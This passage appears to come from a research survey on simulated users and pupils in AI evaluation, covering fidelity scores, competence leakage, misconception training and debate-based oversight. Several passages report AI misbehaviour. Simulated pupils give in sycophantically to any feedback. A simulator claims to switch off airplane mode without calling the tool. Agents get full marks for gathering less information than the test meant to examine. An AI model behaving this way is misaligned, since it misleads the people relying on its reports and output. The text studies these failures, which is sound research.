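These rules make it clear whether a disclosure came too early, which a general instruction to be discreet does not. They also make the agent's progress easy to count, since each piece of information released was missing at the start.

The third rule makes the simulated user less forthcoming than most people. A real customer asked about requirements for the meal might well mention the private room and the budget too, so agents that ask broad, natural questions do worse than they would with a real person. Under the second rule, if the simulator fails to recognise a relevant question, the user says she has no preference about something she cares about, and a sensible agent will stop asking. Zhang and colleagues think their results overstate the benefit of asking, because their simulated user never refuses to elaborate,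 changes the subject or gives half an answer.

All five rules are instructions to a model that is given the whole table. The same model matches the question to the table and writes the reply in a single step, so no outside check prevents it from disclosing something early. A stricter design would have a separate program match the question to the table and pass only the released pieces to the model that writes the reply. This would extend the idea behind Zhang's character view from what a person could perceive to what she has reason to say. The disadvantage is that the simulated user couldn't turn down a restaurant as too expensive if the writing model hadn't been given the budget.

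A task description can also give away a hidden fact that the agent should learn from its conversation with the simulated user. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent's memory retains about a user after many ordinary tasks. To prevent such leaks, a separate model that isn't shown the hidden fact reads each task description and rejects or rewrites any task that reveals the answer. *MEMAUDIT* also labels the simulator as too strict when the conversation reached the right topic but the simulated user did not elaborate. Without this label, these cases would count as the agent's failure to learn something the user never told it.

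### Measuring the simulated user instead of the agent

Jain and Sandhu checked whether simulated users follow their instructions in the τ-bench family of tests. They used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and gave it 375 tasks in telecom support, airline bookings, retail and banking. Each of seven models played the user once per task.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for the user's behaviour. Each criterion had to quote the passage in the user's instructions on which it rests. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. If c₁ to c_m are the applicable criteria, each equal to 1 if the user met it and 0 otherwise, the conversation's score is

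f = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m,

so a single violation brings it to zero. The User Fidelity Score is the average of f over all conversations. It measures fidelity to the specification, and Jain and Sandhu stress that it doesn't measure realism.

| Simulated user | Agent's task score | User Fidelity Score | User's cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | $0.184 |
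| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 | $0.014 |

The same agent scored anywhere from .644 to .796 depending on which model played the user. Most of the difference between the two extremes comes from airline and retail tasks. On retail, the agent scored .588 with GPT-5.4-mini as the user and .886 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These retail scores are somewhat noisy because they come from one conversation for each of 114 tasks, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Anyone comparing two agents' published scores therefore needs to know whether the same model played the user in both tests.

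An agent can score well on a task even when the simulated user breaks its instructions. The agent scored nearly the same with Qwen3.6-35B as the simulated user as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Qwen broke its instructions far more often. Across all seven simulators, the simulated user failed at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

### Why the task score misses early disclosure

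The most common failure was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. The user is supposed to wait for the agent to ask for specific information, but in one telecom task, Qwen3.6-35B began by giving the user's name and phone number. When the user disclosed something too early, the agent's pass rate was only 4.3 percentage points lower on average, and whether it fell or rose varied between simulators and types of task. When the user departed from the goal, for instance by ending the conversation too soon, the pass rate was 51.5 points lower, but there were only 134 such cases.

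The task score is insensitive to early disclosure because it depends mainly on the final state of the database. Suppose an agent needs a customer's phone number to find her account. It can make the same changes to the database, and get the same score, whether it asks for the number or receives it in the first message. If the user departs from her goal, however, the final state usually changes and the score falls.

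In successful conversations where the user disclosed information early, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions than in other successful conversations. It therefore got full marks for doing less of the work the test was meant to examine. This matters more if a developer trains an agent against such a user, because the training would reward the agent for gathering less information. Jain and Sandhu have not measured what an agent learns from such training.

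The small effect on the pass rate may not hold for other agents. GPT-5.5 is capable and would probably have asked for the phone number anyway, but a weaker agent that forgets to ask could gain a lot from a user who volunteers it. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because tasks that invite early disclosure may differ in difficulty from those that don't. An experimenter could settle both points by running the same tasks with several agents and a scripted user who either waits to be asked or discloses everything at once.

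The grader also misses some failures. In telecom tasks, a program can check whether the user took the required actions on her phone. In 54 conversations she had not, but the grader passed her on every criterion in 23 of them. In a separate example, Gemma-26B wrote that it was switching off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so.

These results are only partly relevant to simulated ignorance. Most of what Jain and Sandhu class as premature disclosure involves things the customer knows, so it is a failure to withhold information. The results concern ignorance when the user gets ahead of the diagnosis or invents information that her blueprint lists as unknown. The criteria mostly don't cover parametric knowledge, because each has to quote the user's instructions. If the instructions don't mention access point names, a customer who understands the term suspiciously well breaks no rule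 and could still get a perfect fidelity score.

### Judges who cannot read the text

Debate experiments, by contrast, withhold information to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge must know less than the systems, and one way to arrange this is to let the stronger models read a text that the judge can't see.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about long stories. Two models that had read the story each argued for a different answer, and a judge who had not read it chose between them. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were real. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with a debate and 48% of the time with only the question and the two answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

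The 48% accuracy is also a check on whether the information was really withheld. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the model judges apparently had no useful knowledge of the stories from their training. Few of the experiments on simulated users include such a check, although it is easy to run. A builder who has left a fact out of the user's prompt can ask the model to guess it and see whether it does better than chance.

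Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the task with the hidden text and added questions in mathematics, programming, logic and image-based reasoning, where a weaker model judged stronger ones with no text withheld. On every task, debate helped judges more than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone when they lacked the text, but the results were mixed when the only gap was in ability.

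Part of this difference is expected, because a judge without the text starts near chance and has a lot to gain from any honest quote, while a judge who can see the whole problem starts with higher accuracy. Still, the mixed results are a reason not to treat a judge without the text as a general stand-in for a person who knows less.

A judge that is missing only a passage can get what it needs from a quote. It understands the language of the story, knows there is a text it hasn't seen, and can tell when a quote supports an answer. Someone who lacks expertise may not understand the quote or see why it matters. The phone customer lacks both information and expertise. The company can tell her in one sentence that it has suspended her account, but she may learn nothing from a sentence in the manual about access point names.

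More recent work still relies on the narrow kind of gap. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses two settings. In one, a planning model has the complete description of a task and an executing model gets only a vague version, so the executing model has to ask for the rest. Once it gets an answer, it can use that information as competently as the planner could.

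The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on data with certain biology removed could help compare missing expertise with a missing passage. After some conversation training, a filtered model could judge debates about that subject with the relevant text, while its unfiltered counterpart judged the same debates without it. If the two judges made the same mistakes, a missing passage would be a reasonable substitute for missing expertise, at least in models. The filtered models can already find the right sentence in a text, so the debates would have to depend on points that a newcomer can't settle that way.

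## Simulated pupils who know too much

Withholding a text, as debate experiments do with their judges, is not enough to simulate a pupil, because pupils lack skills as well as information. Pupils who get things wrong also tend to have a method. A child who works out 325 − 74 as 351 probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. To play this child, a model has to apply the wrong method to new numbers, defend it, and still get the right answer on problems where it happens to work. Because the child is there to learn, the simulated pupil should eventually change its method, but only for reasons that would change a child's mind.

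### The competence paradox

Yuan and colleagues call this conflict the competence paradox. Developers train language models to be broadly capable and to correct themselves, and builders then ask them to behave like someone with partial knowledge. The models can reply fluently but make errors that are only superficial departures from an expert's reasoning, with no stable misconception behind them. For older rule-based pupils, programmers wrote the faulty procedures explicitly, which made the errors easy to inspect. But writing them took a lot of work, and the approach extended poorly to open conversation.

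Yuan and colleagues require a simulated pupil to show the same misconception in its explanations as in its answers. Both must follow from the stated gaps in its knowledge and stay the same when a teacher rewords a question or asks a similar one. On everything else, the pupil should use no expert shortcuts and make no random errors.

To make this checkable, they want every builder to publish an Epistemic State Specification, which covers the pupil's knowledge, sources of error and changes during teaching. A label from E0 to E4 summarises it:

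| Level | What governs the pupil's behaviour | Invented example for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing explicit | "Act like a child who is bad at subtraction" |
| E1, static bounded | A fixed list of knowledge, skills or errors | Knows subtraction facts up to 20, cannot borrow |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | An outside signal, such as the pupil's place in a course | Can borrow once the class has finished unit 4 |
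| E3, misconception-structured | An explicit, stable misconception or partial procedure | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column |
| E4, calibrated or learned | A state and rules of change fitted to data from real learners | Makes errors and improves at rates estimated from pupils' records |

The label can't replace the specification, because it mixes the source of a pupil's errors with how the pupil changes. A pupil with one fixed misconception who never learns fits both E1 and E3.

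Yuan and colleagues developed the framework from earlier literature and did not test it, so it is unknown whether a carefully specified simulator leaks less than a vaguely described one.

### A specification for a pupil who subtracts wrongly

The following example condenses the profile of Raphael, a simulated third-grader in a study by Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*:

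- **Level:** E3, with no lasting change during the conversation.
- **What he can use:** subtraction facts up to 20, which he knows by heart; the names of the ones, tens and hundreds places; carrying in addition.
- **What he cannot use:** borrowing from the next column; checking a subtraction by adding.
- **Source of errors:** when the starting number is above 20, he takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column.
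- **Response to teaching:** he follows directions on the current problem and returns to his own method on the next one.

This profile is precise enough to check a simulation against. Raphael should answer 43 to both 68 − 25 and 65 − 28, although only the first answer is correct. He is too competent if he answers 37 to 65 − 28, and not competent enough if he says he can't do 68 − 25. The profile still leaves some things open, such as how he would react if a teacher pointed out that 351 is more than the 325 he started with.

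### What leaked in conversations with teachers

Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations in which trainee and practising teachers talked to simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil utterances. Besides Raphael, the pupils were Cecilia, a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and Caleb, a fifth-grader who has to identify a white powder. Caleb believes he must compare all five of the powder's properties before he can name it. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two.

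Human annotators marked the utterances that violated a pupil's profile. Four language models then sorted these violations into types, and the researchers decided the 22% of cases in which fewer than three models agreed. The researchers use the term "competence leakage" for a pupil showing more ability than the profile allows, and they distinguish two forms.

In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses facts or methods that the profile rules out. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, Raphael correctly answered 295, but his faulty method gives 315. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices an error it shouldn't notice, or learns when it shouldn't. Raphael once diagnosed his own mistake as a teacher would, explaining that he had gone wrong "by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time".

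| Scenario | Pupil utterances | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (Cecilia) | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Mystery powder (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The percentages are shares of violations, not of all utterances. Xu and colleagues conclude that most violations make the pupil too competent. This is clear for Raphael and Caleb, but for Cecilia the two forms of leakage together make up at most 44% of violations. Her other violations were failures to show something the pupil should know, or different breaches of the profile, such as refusing to look at the work again when she should have agreed. The gap between the two forms of leakage also depends on what the teachers asked, because a pupil who is never invited to reflect on an error has little occasion for metacognition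 leakage.

We can't tell from these figures how often simulated pupils leak. There are 488 violations in 3,339 utterances, or 14.6%, but Xu and colleagues chose the conversations because each contained at least one violation. Adding an equal number of conversations of the same length without violations, for example, would lower the rate to about 7%.

### Replaying the failures

Xu and colleagues next tested whether the same situations would produce violations again. They took cases of excess competence from Raphael's and Caleb's conversations and put the teacher's last question to five model configurations, three times each, under four protocols. The prompt always included the pupil's profile. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, violated the profile again.

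| What the model received | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The question, with the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation replayed turn by turn, then the question | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation with the model's own replies, then the question | 70.0% | 33.3% |

For Raphael, violations rose from 61.7% with a single question to between 70.0% and 90.0% in conversation. Four of the five configurations had their lowest rates with the single question. A builder who tests a simulated pupil only with separate questions may therefore miss many failures that appear in a lesson.

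It is less clear that conversation itself causes these failures. The researchers selected moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had failed in a particular conversation, so restoring that conversation also restores the conditions for the failure. A fair comparison would include moments at which the pupil had stayed in character, since it might fail at some of those when given the question without the conversation.

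The restored conversations also contain the pupil's earlier slips. Raphael's conversations averaged more than five violations each, and a model that reads a Raphael who has already borrowed correctly may continue in the same way. The last protocol avoids this because the model writes all of the pupil's replies, and this protocol's rates were closest to those for the single question. The difference for Raphael was then about 8 points, which is not much for a small test, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 subtraction cases and 17 powder cases. The scoring is also uncertain. Four models judged the replies, and when people reviewed about 200 on which at least three of the models had agreed, they confirmed 81% of the verdicts.

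More capable models generally violated the profile less often, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort did slightly better on single questions than it did without reasoning, but worse under all three protocols that involved a conversation. This comparison covers only one model, though the experiments on hidden facts and prompted cutoffs also gave mixed results for reasoning.

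### Giving in to any correction

Raphael's profile forbids him to learn, which suits a teacher practising how to find out what a child thinks. A teacher practising explanations needs a simulated pupil who gives up a misconception only once the teaching addresses it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) calls this misconception faithfulness.

They tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics problems from two collections, Malrule and Eedi, in which each wrong answer comes with a known misconception. The prompt told the model that it was a student who believed its wrong answer was correct. A teacher then responded in one of three ways:

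- Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different but plausible misconception.
- Generic feedback was always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of pupils who switch to the correct answer after each kind of feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A pupil who changes only after the relevant explanation scores 1, and one who changes equally often after anything scores 0. These are some of the results on Malrule:

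| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | +0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | +0.02 |

Across all models, both collections and two versions of the prompt, the score never exceeded 0.14. The Llama models scored slightly above zero mostly because they did worse after generic feedback, not because they distinguished relevant from irrelevant explanations.

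In one problem, the pupil had answered 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution. The misaligned feedback was about splitting the expression inside the bars. The simulated pupil replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can never be negative, which the teacher hadn't mentioned. Do and colleagues conclude from replies like this that the models solve the problem again from their own knowledge. The models rarely agreed without giving any reasoning, so "sycophantic" describes the outcome better than it describes how they responded.

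A trainee teacher who practised on such a pupil would find that "try again" works more than 90% of the time. Yuan and colleagues warn that a pupil who improves after any hint gives teachers the illusion of effective practice and rewards superficial teaching.

The test is harder on the models than it may seem, because the prompt contained the wrong answer and the model had to infer the misconception behind it. Do and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the pupil first explains its answer. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the intended misconception well, then abandoned it after any feedback. A model with the misconception written into its prompt might still hold on to it better.

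This difference probably also explains why stronger models did better in Xu and colleagues' replays but tended to be less selective in Do and colleagues' test. Raphael's profile includes his method and an instruction not to learn another, and more capable models are better at following written instructions. Do and colleagues' test had no such instruction, and more capable models mainly solved the problem more often. Neither study gave the same lessons to real children, so the score a real class would get is unknown. Some children do spot a careless slip when a teacher tells them to try again.

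Do and colleagues then trained two small models to be selective about which feedback they accepted. GPT-4o-mini wrote example replies in which the pupil accepted targeted feedback but otherwise defended the answer, kept it or became confused. Training on these replies raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.447 and 0.090.

Further training with a reward helped in most cases. After targeted feedback, a pupil earned 1 for switching to the correct answer and −1 for not switching. After the other two kinds, it earned −0.5 for switching and 0.5 for not switching. If all three kinds are equally common, the average reward is

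⅓(2F_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − F_M) + ⅓(½ − F_G) = ⅔ SFS,

so a higher reward means a higher score. The gains also carried over from one collection of problems to the other. But the example replies leave out a common reaction. A child who hears "try again" may well come up with a different wrong answer, and Do and colleagues did not count that as acceptable behaviour.

### Teaching a model one misconception

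A builder can also train a model on the wrong method itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, wrote a program that solves linear equations step by step, either correctly or with a chosen error. One error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so 5x = 3(x + 4) becomes 5x = 3x + 4 and the pupil gets x = 2 instead of 6.

The researchers first trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on correct solutions until they solved at least 90% of problems. They then added between 100 and 3,200 examples of a single misconception. To count as a successful novice, a model had to reproduce the error on at least 90% of the problems where it applies and solve at least 90% of the others correctly. These conditions closely match Yuan and colleagues' requirements of a consistent misconception and competence elsewhere.

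Models trained on the misconception alone usually failed the second condition, because they learned the error but also became worse at unrelated problems. Mixing in correct solutions, in some cases only a quarter as many as the erroneous ones, largely prevented this without weakening the misconception. Some errors were also much easier to teach than others. In an earlier study, *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), a model reproduced one error (dividing only one side of an equation) 94.5% of the time after 100 examples, while others were hard to teach.

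The models needed the worked steps to reproduce the misconceptions reliably. When Liu and colleagues gave only the final wrong answers, the models did so less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. You can't tell from the answer x = 2 alone which step went wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use real pupils' work, because schools and learning platforms usually record only final answers. Liu and colleagues generated all their examples with a program, so their results don't show whether a model could learn from the messier working of real children.

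### Training on learners' own answers

*StudentSim* takes the other route and learns from what real people answered. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, built separate simulators of 60 individuals: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 mathematics students. Each person had left too few records to train a model from scratch, so the training had two stages:

1. A 4-billion-parameter model trains on the pooled records of 100 chess players, or of 200 learners in each of the other subjects. It picks up common mistakes and how to respond to a tutor.
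2. A copy of this model trains further on one person's records. There are 1,000 of these for a chess player, 73 for a writer and 153 for a mathematics student.

In 80% of the training examples, the target is what the person did, whether that was a chess move, an essay with its errors, or a chosen answer. The rest start from a real mistake and add a tutor's guidance, and their target is always the correct answer, not the person's next attempt. The chess and mathematics guidance came from language models, so the learners never saw it.

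Yang and colleagues tested two of the simulator's abilities on later records from the same people. The first, behavioural fidelity, is how closely its responses match the person's own, which for essays means a similar rate and mix of errors. The second, guidance responsiveness, is how often it gives the correct answer after guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
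|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

StudentSim did better than GPT-5.4 throughout, but each of its fidelity results needs its own baseline. In chess, StudentSim's prompt listed five likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts how people of a given strength play, while GPT-5.4's prompt did not. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, so a fairer estimate of the gain from training is about 0.06.

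In mathematics, the students' recorded answers were correct on 70.6% of the test problems. A program that ignored the student and always chose the correct option would therefore score 0.706, beating StudentSim's 0.638. Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a simulated pupil reproduces wrong answers, which matter most. Judging that would require the score on the 29.4% of problems that the students got wrong.

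Liu and colleagues' results suggest why these might be difficult. StudentSim's mathematics records contain only the chosen answers, and in their tests, training on that kind of data failed to teach a faulty procedure even with many more examples. The simulator may learn which topics a student tends to get wrong without learning the method behind the errors. The tests differ, though, because StudentSim only has to pick one of four options.

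The responsiveness test does not measure selectivity either, because all the guidance in it was relevant. A simulator that gave the correct answer after any comment at all would get full marks, but it would score zero by Do and colleagues' standard. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to train tutors, and they leave it to studies with people to establish what a particular student would do after guidance. The mathematics figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the same trained model scored 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in the next on a sample of 315 records. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences and report stable results on the full set of 879.

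They also used a simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding the tutor when the simulated player's next move improved. Eight competitive players rated the advice and found no misleading factual error in 90.5% of this tutor's responses, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil and 75.7% for one without this training. But the StudentSim reward included two extra components, one of which penalised wrong descriptions of the board. That component could account for much of the gain in accuracy, regardless of the quality of the simulated pupil.

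### Does the training remove competence or cover it?

Most of the evidence points to covering. Liu and colleagues also trained models on ten misconceptions at once. With 100 to 800 examples of each, these models became steadily better at reproducing the errors, while their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. This shows that a model can learn a faulty method without losing the right one, which the researchers intended because they wanted a tutor who knows how pupils go wrong. The models trained on a single misconception did get worse at solving problems correctly, but they may have either lost the right method or stopped using it.

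In StudentSim, the simulated student imitates a learner until it receives guidance, then solves problems better than the untrained model. With guidance, the model chose the correct mathematics answer 61% of the time before training and 92% after. When the tutor only asked leading questions, the figures were 48% and 88%.

An experiment with the chess simulator suggests that a small amount of training on guidance can greatly change how a simulator responds to it. With no guidance examples in the pooled training data, the simulator found the best move after guidance 17% of the time. When 2.5% of the examples contained guidance, it did so 83% of the time, and its agreement with the players' own moves hardly changed. Some of the guidance named the best move, so part of this increase may be copying.

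Yang and colleagues, like Do and colleagues, trained a small set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged. The Python novice made by unlearning was trained in the same way. Switching off the added parameters restores the fully competent model, so the training has deleted nothing. This doesn't prove that the competence affects the pupil's replies while the parameters are switched on.

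Do and colleagues' selective pupils may even depend on the model's hidden competence. To tell whether feedback addresses the mistake behind a wrong answer, a model has to work out what the mistake was, most easily by comparing the answer with the correct solution. A child doesn't need to diagnose the error, because the explanation either makes sense to them or doesn't.

Covered competence may do no harm if it never affects what the pupil says. Raphael's two problems can be used to test whether it does. He finds 68 − 25 and 65 − 28 equally easy, so he should be equally sure that the answer to each is 43. If the simulator hesitates more, asks for help more often or gives in to a teacher's doubts sooner on the problem where 43 is wrong, the correct answer is influencing its behaviour. A tester could run many such pairs without access to the model's weights. The pairs should also appear as word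 problems and in the middle of long conversations, because a simulated pupil trained on written sums may drop its method elsewhere.

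## How simulated users compare with real ones

Like most tests described so far, Raphael's paired subtraction problems compare a simulated person with a written description. A simulator can pass every such test and still show ignorance in a way that no real person does. It may reply "I'm not familiar with that term" every time the assistant mentions access point names, whereas a real customer might confuse the term with her Wi-Fi password, pretend to understand, or close the chat.

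Only data from people can tell a builder how often each of these happens. The things to compare are:

- which questions people get wrong, or which steps they can't do;
- which wrong answers they give;
- what they ask about, and what they don't think to ask;
- which words they use for things they have no name for;
- when they give up, and when they accept a bad answer.

Most studies measure several of these together, along with habits unrelated to knowledge, such as politeness. A difference between simulators and people is therefore often weak evidence about how well simulators imitate ignorance.

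### Pupils who get too few questions wrong

School tests are a good place to look for excess knowledge because pupils do little except answer questions. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 gave to questions about texts they had read. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student might not always be right.

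The pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly and the models 95.6% to 98.5%. GPT-5.4, the more capable model, scored higher than GPT-4o-mini and so was less like the pupils. Balog and Bakken compared the distributions of individual scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means identical. A second group of real pupils, from other classes, differed from the first by 0.006. The models differed from the pupils by 0.634 to 0.773, more than random guessing did (0.518).

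The comparison of spreads is slightly unfair, because every simulated pupil had the same description, and even a perfect imitation of one typical pupil would vary less than a real group. But the shared description doesn't explain an average of 97%. This study comes close to isolating excess ability, but it doesn't isolate missing facts, because everyone had the text in front of them and the real pupils mostly lacked reading skill and vocabulary. Some of the real pupils' errors may also come from haste.

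Balog and Bakken's remedy resembles context withholding. The model extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then answers using only those. Balog and Bakken report that this significantly narrows the gap. The model's errors may still differ from a child's, since they will miss different questions if the model keeps the most important statements and the child remembers the most vivid ones.

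Results in mathematics are similar. *Can Large Language Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with fourth-graders who took TIMSS, an international test, in 2011. The simulated pupils scored too high and varied too little, and GPT-5 was further off than GPT-4o. Telling the models which skills a pupil had mastered, along with some personal background, increased the variation only modestly. The questions also had low discrimination when the models answered them, meaning they did little to separate stronger pupils from weaker ones. A fractions question, for example, can't separate pupils who understand fractions from those who don't if the model answers it correctly for both.

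*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in trials of new test questions. One way around this problem is to use models that actually differ in ability. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work that built groups of examinees from models of different sizes and families. A weak model doesn't have to suppress a correct answer, but the gaps in its knowledge depend on its training and may not match those of a weak pupil.

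### Which mistakes they make

A simulated user needs to make the same kinds of errors as real users, as well as score lower. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* that prompted models usually write almost perfect code, and that inserting random bugs produces mistakes that don't come from flawed reasoning.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated pupils' errors with real ones, using online chats between tutors and middle-school pupils about mathematics problems. At each pupil turn in 382 test conversations, the simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the next message. Language models compared this message with the one the pupil wrote. The table gives the percentage of turns that matched. The second column covers turns where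 the tutor had asked a question, and the third covers turns where the pupil had made an error.

| Simulator | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 50 | 59 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with a similar conversation as an example | 51 | 60 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 58 | 59 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on pupils' messages | 66 | 56 | 8.2 |
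| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on pupils' messages | 67 | 57 | 6.6 |

The same-error figures come closest to measuring ignorance, but they combine two failures. A simulator that doesn't repeat the pupil's error may have answered correctly, which shows excess knowledge, or made a different mistake, which doesn't. Reporting how often each simulator was right on the turns that the pupil got wrong would separate the two. It is also hard to judge how poor 8% is without knowing how often a second pupil makes the same error at the same point.

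The other columns mostly measure general likeness, and the second can even give higher scores to simulators that know too much, as agreement with the mathematics students did in the StudentSim tests. If students answer 70% of questions correctly, a simulator that is always right matches them 70% of the time, while one that is right on a random 70% of questions matches them only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This may be why the prompted models did slightly better than the trained ones in that column.

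Training simulated users to resemble real ones overall can also make their errors less realistic. Scarlatos and colleagues trained the two Llama models further to raise the average of seven similarity scores. The same-error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.8% in the smaller model and from 6.6% to 5.3% in the larger one, though no other score fell.

### Matching a population or a person

The simulator that is right on a random 70% of questions matches real users as a population but not as individuals. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) measures these two kinds of match separately. It uses two measures for individuals: the share of student–question pairs on which the real and simulated results agree, and the rank correlation between students' real and simulated accuracy. It compares the populations by the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of accuracy, which is roughly how far the simulated scores would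 have to move to match the real ones. Randomly changing which simulated student is paired with which real one would leave this distance unchanged but worsen both individual measures.

A test of an assistant may only need simulated customers who are realistic as a group, but each customer still has to be consistent. If 30% of real customers know what an access point name is, a simulator could match that figure by having every customer know it in 30% of their messages. The same customer would then explain the term in one message and ask what it means in the next.

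Matching a simulated user to a particular person also takes records that rarely exist. In the English learners' writing that Yang and colleagues used for StudentSim, the median learner had written three essays.

### How much a description of knowledge helps

*SimulatorArena* is one of the few comparisons to test a description of the user's knowledge separately from other parts of the prompt. Dou and colleagues had 107 people talk to nine assistants, in 450 conversations about mathematics problems and 459 about writing a document. GPT-4o then simulated these users. In the mathematics task, the knowledge section of each user's profile listed the concepts needed for the problem and rated how well the person knew each one, from "not introduced" to "knows well". Other sections described writing style and interaction style, such as how often the person asked for clarification.

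The main measure is how well ratings of the assistants in simulated conversations correlate with the ratings people gave. These are the results for mathematics, with and without a limit on the length of the simulated user's messages:

| Profile in the prompt | No length limit | Length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Writing style | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Interaction style | 0.77 | 0.75 |
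| All three | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Adding the knowledge part raised the correlation by 0.09 without the limit and lowered it by 0.03 with the limit. Each correlation was calculated from 27 averages (nine assistants at three levels of difficulty), so differences of this size may be noise. Across the 427 individual conversations, the knowledge part raised the correlation in both cases, from 0.27 to 0.30 and from 0.26 to 0.33. It also slightly improved the prediction of whether the user would reach the right answer. Describing what a user knows therefore probably helps a little, but in this task describing how the user interacts helped more.

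Even these gains may overstate how much a profile would help simulate a new user, because GPT-4o inferred each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to reproduce. A label such as "struggling" therefore partly reflects how that conversation went. The experiment also isolated the effect of describing a user's knowledge, but did not check that the simulator lacked the knowledge the user lacked. With only the knowledge profile, simulated users wrote 97 words per message, compared with 16 for people.

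In one pair of conversations in the paper, a person and a simulated user both try to find pairs of whole numbers whose harmonic mean is 20. The person asks what a harmonic mean is, then what a reciprocal is, and later guesses 5 and 15. The simulated user, which had no profile, knows too much from the start. It begins by stating the correct formula and claims to be confused by the algebra. When the tutor makes a mistake in factoring, the simulated user accepts it and works carefully to three pairs whose harmonic mean is actually 10. It could have checked these pairs with the formula, but it accepts them, and the tutor congratulates it.

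### Shoppers with the same instructions

Scores in customer-service tests depend on which model plays the user, and *Lost in Simulation* also compares these models with people. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, had a success rate of 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators and 45.2% with participants in the United States.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the participants did only 18 of the tasks. The researchers chose those 18 by running every task five times with GPT-4o as the user and picking three at each success level from 0% to 100%. The average with the simulated user on those tasks is therefore 50% by design, and the overall gap is about 5 points, not 20 or 30.

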